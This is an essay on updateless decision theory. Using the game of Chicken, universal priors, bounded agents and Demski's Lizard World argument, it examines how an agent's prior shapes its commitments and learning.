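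That seems right if Alice endorses the 20%. If she had thought of crazy opponents before the game, she would have planned to swerve, and normal opponents would also have dared. But this doesn't end the race to commit. Opponents still have a reason to act crazy when they face agents who haven't yet considered that anyone might, so players compete to influence those agents' priors.

### Alice with a universal prior

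Macé and colleagues apply their analysis to bounded agents, who can fail to conceive of a hypothesis. A defender of the completeness claim can therefore accept the analysis and reply that an ideal agent would never be in Alice's position.

If Alice has a universal prior, her hypothesis class already includes an opponent that always dares, because that is one of the shortest programs an opponent could have. Her policy specifies what she will do after every possible sequence of observations, including a dare. When the opponent dares, no new hypothesis occurs to her and she has nothing to reconsider. Closed-minded and open-minded agents behave differently only when their awareness grows, so this Alice behaves the same whether she is closed-minded or open-minded, and no opponent can exploit her by giving her a new idea.

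The prior also determines p, the probability that the opponent is the crazy type who always dares. Suppose that "always dares" takes 20 bits to describe. A normal opponent has to work out Alice's response to each move and pick the move with the better result, which might take 200 bits to describe. (Both figures are invented and leave out anything that both hypotheses need, such as the rules of the game.) The prior odds then favour the crazy type by 2^180, or about 10^54, to one. For practical purposes p is 1, so Alice swerves whenever her opponent dares, and every normal opponent can safely dare.

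For Alice to dare, the normal type would need more than nine times the weight of the crazy type, so its description would have to be at least four bits shorter. That seems unlikely, since a rule for predicting somebody should be longer than a rule for always doing the same thing. Under the universal prior, the crazy type doesn't surprise Alice, but she plays as if deterrence were impossible, and would do so even if only one opponent in a million were crazy.

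The result isn't quite inevitable, because description lengths depend on the universal machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for "make the best reply to the other player's policy", describing a normal opponent might take 10 bits and describing a crazy one 20. The odds would then favour the normal type by about 1,000 to one, so Alice would dare.

This gives Alice something to be open-minded about. Macé and colleagues think agents should plausibly be able to revisit their commitments if they discover better principles for setting priors. Alice might come to believe that she has used the wrong machine. Broadening her hypothesis class wouldn't rule this out, because the class contains hypotheses about opponents, not about which machine she ought to use. Her closed-minded and open-minded versions therefore coincide only as long as she doesn't reconsider the weights.

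### An Alice nobody can predict

The comparison also assumes that the normal opponent is in the class, which requires a program that can compute Alice's policy. If Alice is an ideal agent, no such program exists, and an opponent who predicts her perfectly gets zero weight, just as AIXI gives no weight to another AIXI. In the original story, Alice knew of normal opponents but overlooked crazy ones, whereas with a standard universal prior she overlooks the normal ones instead.

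She would have little chance of noticing it. Since she swerves against a dare, normal opponents dare every time, exactly as "always dares" predicts. Her class also contains imitations of a normal opponent that predict some simpler agent instead of her, but changing her policy would not change what those opponents do, so they give her no reason to dare.

A shared reflective oracle, like the one Wyeth and colleagues use, would restore the normal opponent to the class. If Alice is bounded, no oracle is needed, because her policy is itself a program that an opponent with enough computing power can run.

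### Adding up payoffs without labels

So far it has not mattered whether Alice understands any of these programs. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009), which introduced the updateless approach, describes an agent that has its own source code and a list of programs, some of which run that code. For each possible output, the agent estimates how the programs would run, and it chooses the output with the highest expected utility. It can do this without a description of what the programs are about.

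For Alice, the calculation with the 20-bit and 200-bit figures looks like this. It also includes an opponent who always swerves, at 20 bits.

| Program | Weight | Payoff if she dares after a dare | Payoff if she swerves after a dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dares | 2^-20 | −10 | −1 |
| Always swerves | 2^-20 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicts Alice and makes the best reply | 2^-200 | 0 | −1 |

Multiplying each payoff by its weight and adding up the columns shows that swerving is better. This calculation doesn't use the names in the first column. An agent that could do it for every program would plan correctly for opponents whom nobody can deter, even without a concept of deterrence. In this respect Chicken is easier than making diamonds, because Alice's payoffs are given as numbers and she doesn't have to find them inside the programs.

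Filling in the payoffs in the last row is difficult because Alice has to know what the program would do if her policy were different. The program may contain a copy of her code, or different code that always gives the same answers. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can tell whether a given piece of code always gives the same answers as Alice's. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for estimating the consequences of a policy, but left open how it would work.

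### What a bounded agent has to recognize

A bounded Alice can't compute the sum. Suppose she works through programs in order of length, as the agent facing the cryptographic generator did, and has reached two that each print "dare". The first always dares, which gives her a reason to swerve. The second dares because it has predicted that she will swerve, so she has a reason to adopt a policy of daring. Although both programs are on her list, she can't plan for a crazy opponent until she sees that only the second program's output depends on her policy.

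She could find out by changing the part of each program that represents her and running it again. But she would first have to locate that part and suspect that the difference matters. On de Canson's refinement view, her awareness would grow when she learned to divide "the opponent dares" into these two cases.

People usually start with a general description, such as "an opponent nobody can deter", and plan for it without writing any program. That one description covers opponents who enjoy crashes, make faulty predictions or have unfamiliar ideas about fairness. It is much more useful to a bounded agent than a long list of programs, and the universal prior doesn't provide it.

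Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, makes a similar argument about open-mindedness in general. Many philosophers hold that an open-minded person should give every coherent hypothesis some positive probability, but Greco argues that only an ideal agent could do this. A bounded agent first has to build a "small world", a simplified picture of its situation with few possibilities, and can use probabilities only within that picture. On this account, whether an agent is open-minded or dogmatic depends on how it builds its small world, which is hard to capture in a formula. Alice's small world had only one kind of opponent in it, so she would not have found the other kind by assigning probabilities more carefully.

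Greco illustrates the difficulty with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not realized that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build a robot that deduces all the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off while this robot is still working out how many times the wheels will turn. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is listing thousands of consequences to ignore.

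### Learning without updating

An agent that updates would cope better with an unexpected dare than an updateless agent. Swerving now loses 1 and daring loses 10, so the agent swerves without needing to know why the opponent dared. However, this same behavior leaves it unable to deter normal opponents. An updateless agent can deter them, but it has to know what kinds of opponent there might have been and how probable each one was.

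Mistakes in the prior therefore do more harm to an updateless agent. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that reasonable priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, but that updatelessness removes this protection. An agent that is also updateless about mathematics might follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation. The essay also notes that theorists of updatelessness disagree about how far back an agent should go for its prior. Macé and colleagues go back only to the start of the game, so their Alice can keep whatever she learned before it. The 2^180 applies in full to an Alice who goes back to before she had observed anything.

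Even this Alice can make some use of evidence, because her policy can depend on what she sees. In one of Dai's examples, an updateless agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best policy is to answer each time with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is also what Bayes's rule gives.

The same thing can happen in Chicken. Suppose Alice has watched her opponent play 100 games against other people, swerving against everyone who would have dared and daring against everyone else. A program that always dares could not have produced this record, so it shouldn't affect what she does after seeing it. A program that behaves like a normal opponent for 100 games and then always dares might take 215 bits (again an invented figure), so it has only about 1/33,000 of the normal type's weight. Alice's best policy is to dare after such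 a record and to swerve without one.

This works as long as no other hypothesis makes Alice's reward depend on what she would do after seeing the record, but a universal prior contains many hypotheses that do.

### Lizard World

Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, uses such hypotheses to argue against combining updatelessness with a very broad prior. The argument starts from counterfactual mugging, a standard puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Someone who has already seen tails has nothing to gain by paying. An updateless agent still pays, because before the toss the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average.

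Suppose the agent's prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards admire agents who update, and they reward anyone whose policy is to behave like such an agent. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay the predictor. It refuses even though it can see that it isn't in Lizard World, because its behaviour on Earth is part of the policy that the lizards would have rewarded.

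Nobody would choose a prior that gives Lizard World 50%, but a universal prior gives some weight to it and to countless similar worlds. If its weight were 2^-50 of Earth's, the lizards would have to offer about 5.6 × 10^18 dollars, and a program can specify a reward that large in a few dozen bits. Demski concludes that an updateless agent with a broad prior will probably fail to learn, and will obey "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards". Bounding the agent's utility would limit what the lizards can offer, though Demski isn't sure this is enough.

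Dai replied in a comment that this problem isn't unique to updateless agents. An agent that updates might give a high prior probability to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life, and nothing it saw would change its mind. Dai asked why a reasonable prior, which would presumably give such gods a low probability, wouldn't solve both problems. Dai sees working out what our priors should be as a task for philosophy that has little to do with learning.

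Demski answered that an agent that updates has more protection. Evidence can count against the god, a simplicity prior may penalize the extra complexity, and people can correct the agent's estimates of value directly. An updateless agent uses only the prior probability of Lizard World, so evidence against being there makes no difference to it, and simplicity doesn't particularly count against the lizards.

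Dai and Demski both have a point. The example of the dogmatist in the warehouse supports Dai's view, because the dogmatist updated on everything it saw and still never put an object on the right. But its problem comes from hypotheses that predict the same observations, so updating can't distinguish between them. An agent that updates can at least drop Lizard World once it finds itself on Earth. Demski's claim about simplicity is less certain, because it depends on how long the programs for such worlds are.

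A commenter on the essay suggested that the lizards might cancel out, because for every world that rewards a policy there is another that punishes it. Demski doubts that everything cancels. With a universal prior, a small difference in description length would upset the balance. If a world that rewards a policy takes 50 bits to describe and one that punishes it takes 53, the punishment offsets only an eighth of an equally large reward.

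### Updating on old evidence only

Demski's remedy is to let the agent learn slowly. At any time, it acts like an updateless agent whose prior has been updated on its older observations. Every observation becomes old enough to count, so the agent eventually stops catering to lizards. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this, and imagines a critic objecting that an agent that updates at all will want to turn itself into one that doesn't. In 2024 Demski could reply that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

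Another suggestion in the 2024 essay is to treat the possible worlds as parties to a bargain, so that gains in one world can't require unlimited sacrifices in the others. Suppose the predictor tosses its coin once but makes its offer five times, and the agent has $500. One simple bargaining rule is to maximize the product of the agent's final wealth after heads and after tails. Under this rule the agent accepts twice, which leaves it with $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails. An agent that maximized its average wealth would accept all five times and have nothing left after tails.

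Slow learning could also help Alice in Chicken. Suppose she has always dared, her opponents have known this, and 30 of the last 1,000 dared anyway. Her prior for the next game would then put p at about 3%, and she would keep daring. She could get this figure by counting crashes, without having any idea why those 30 opponents dared.

But the Alice with the 2^180 odds swerves from the start, so normal and crazy opponents both dare in every game, and she can't tell them apart from her own games. To learn how many of her opponents she could have deterred, she would have to watch other people play or risk a crash that is almost certain under her prior.
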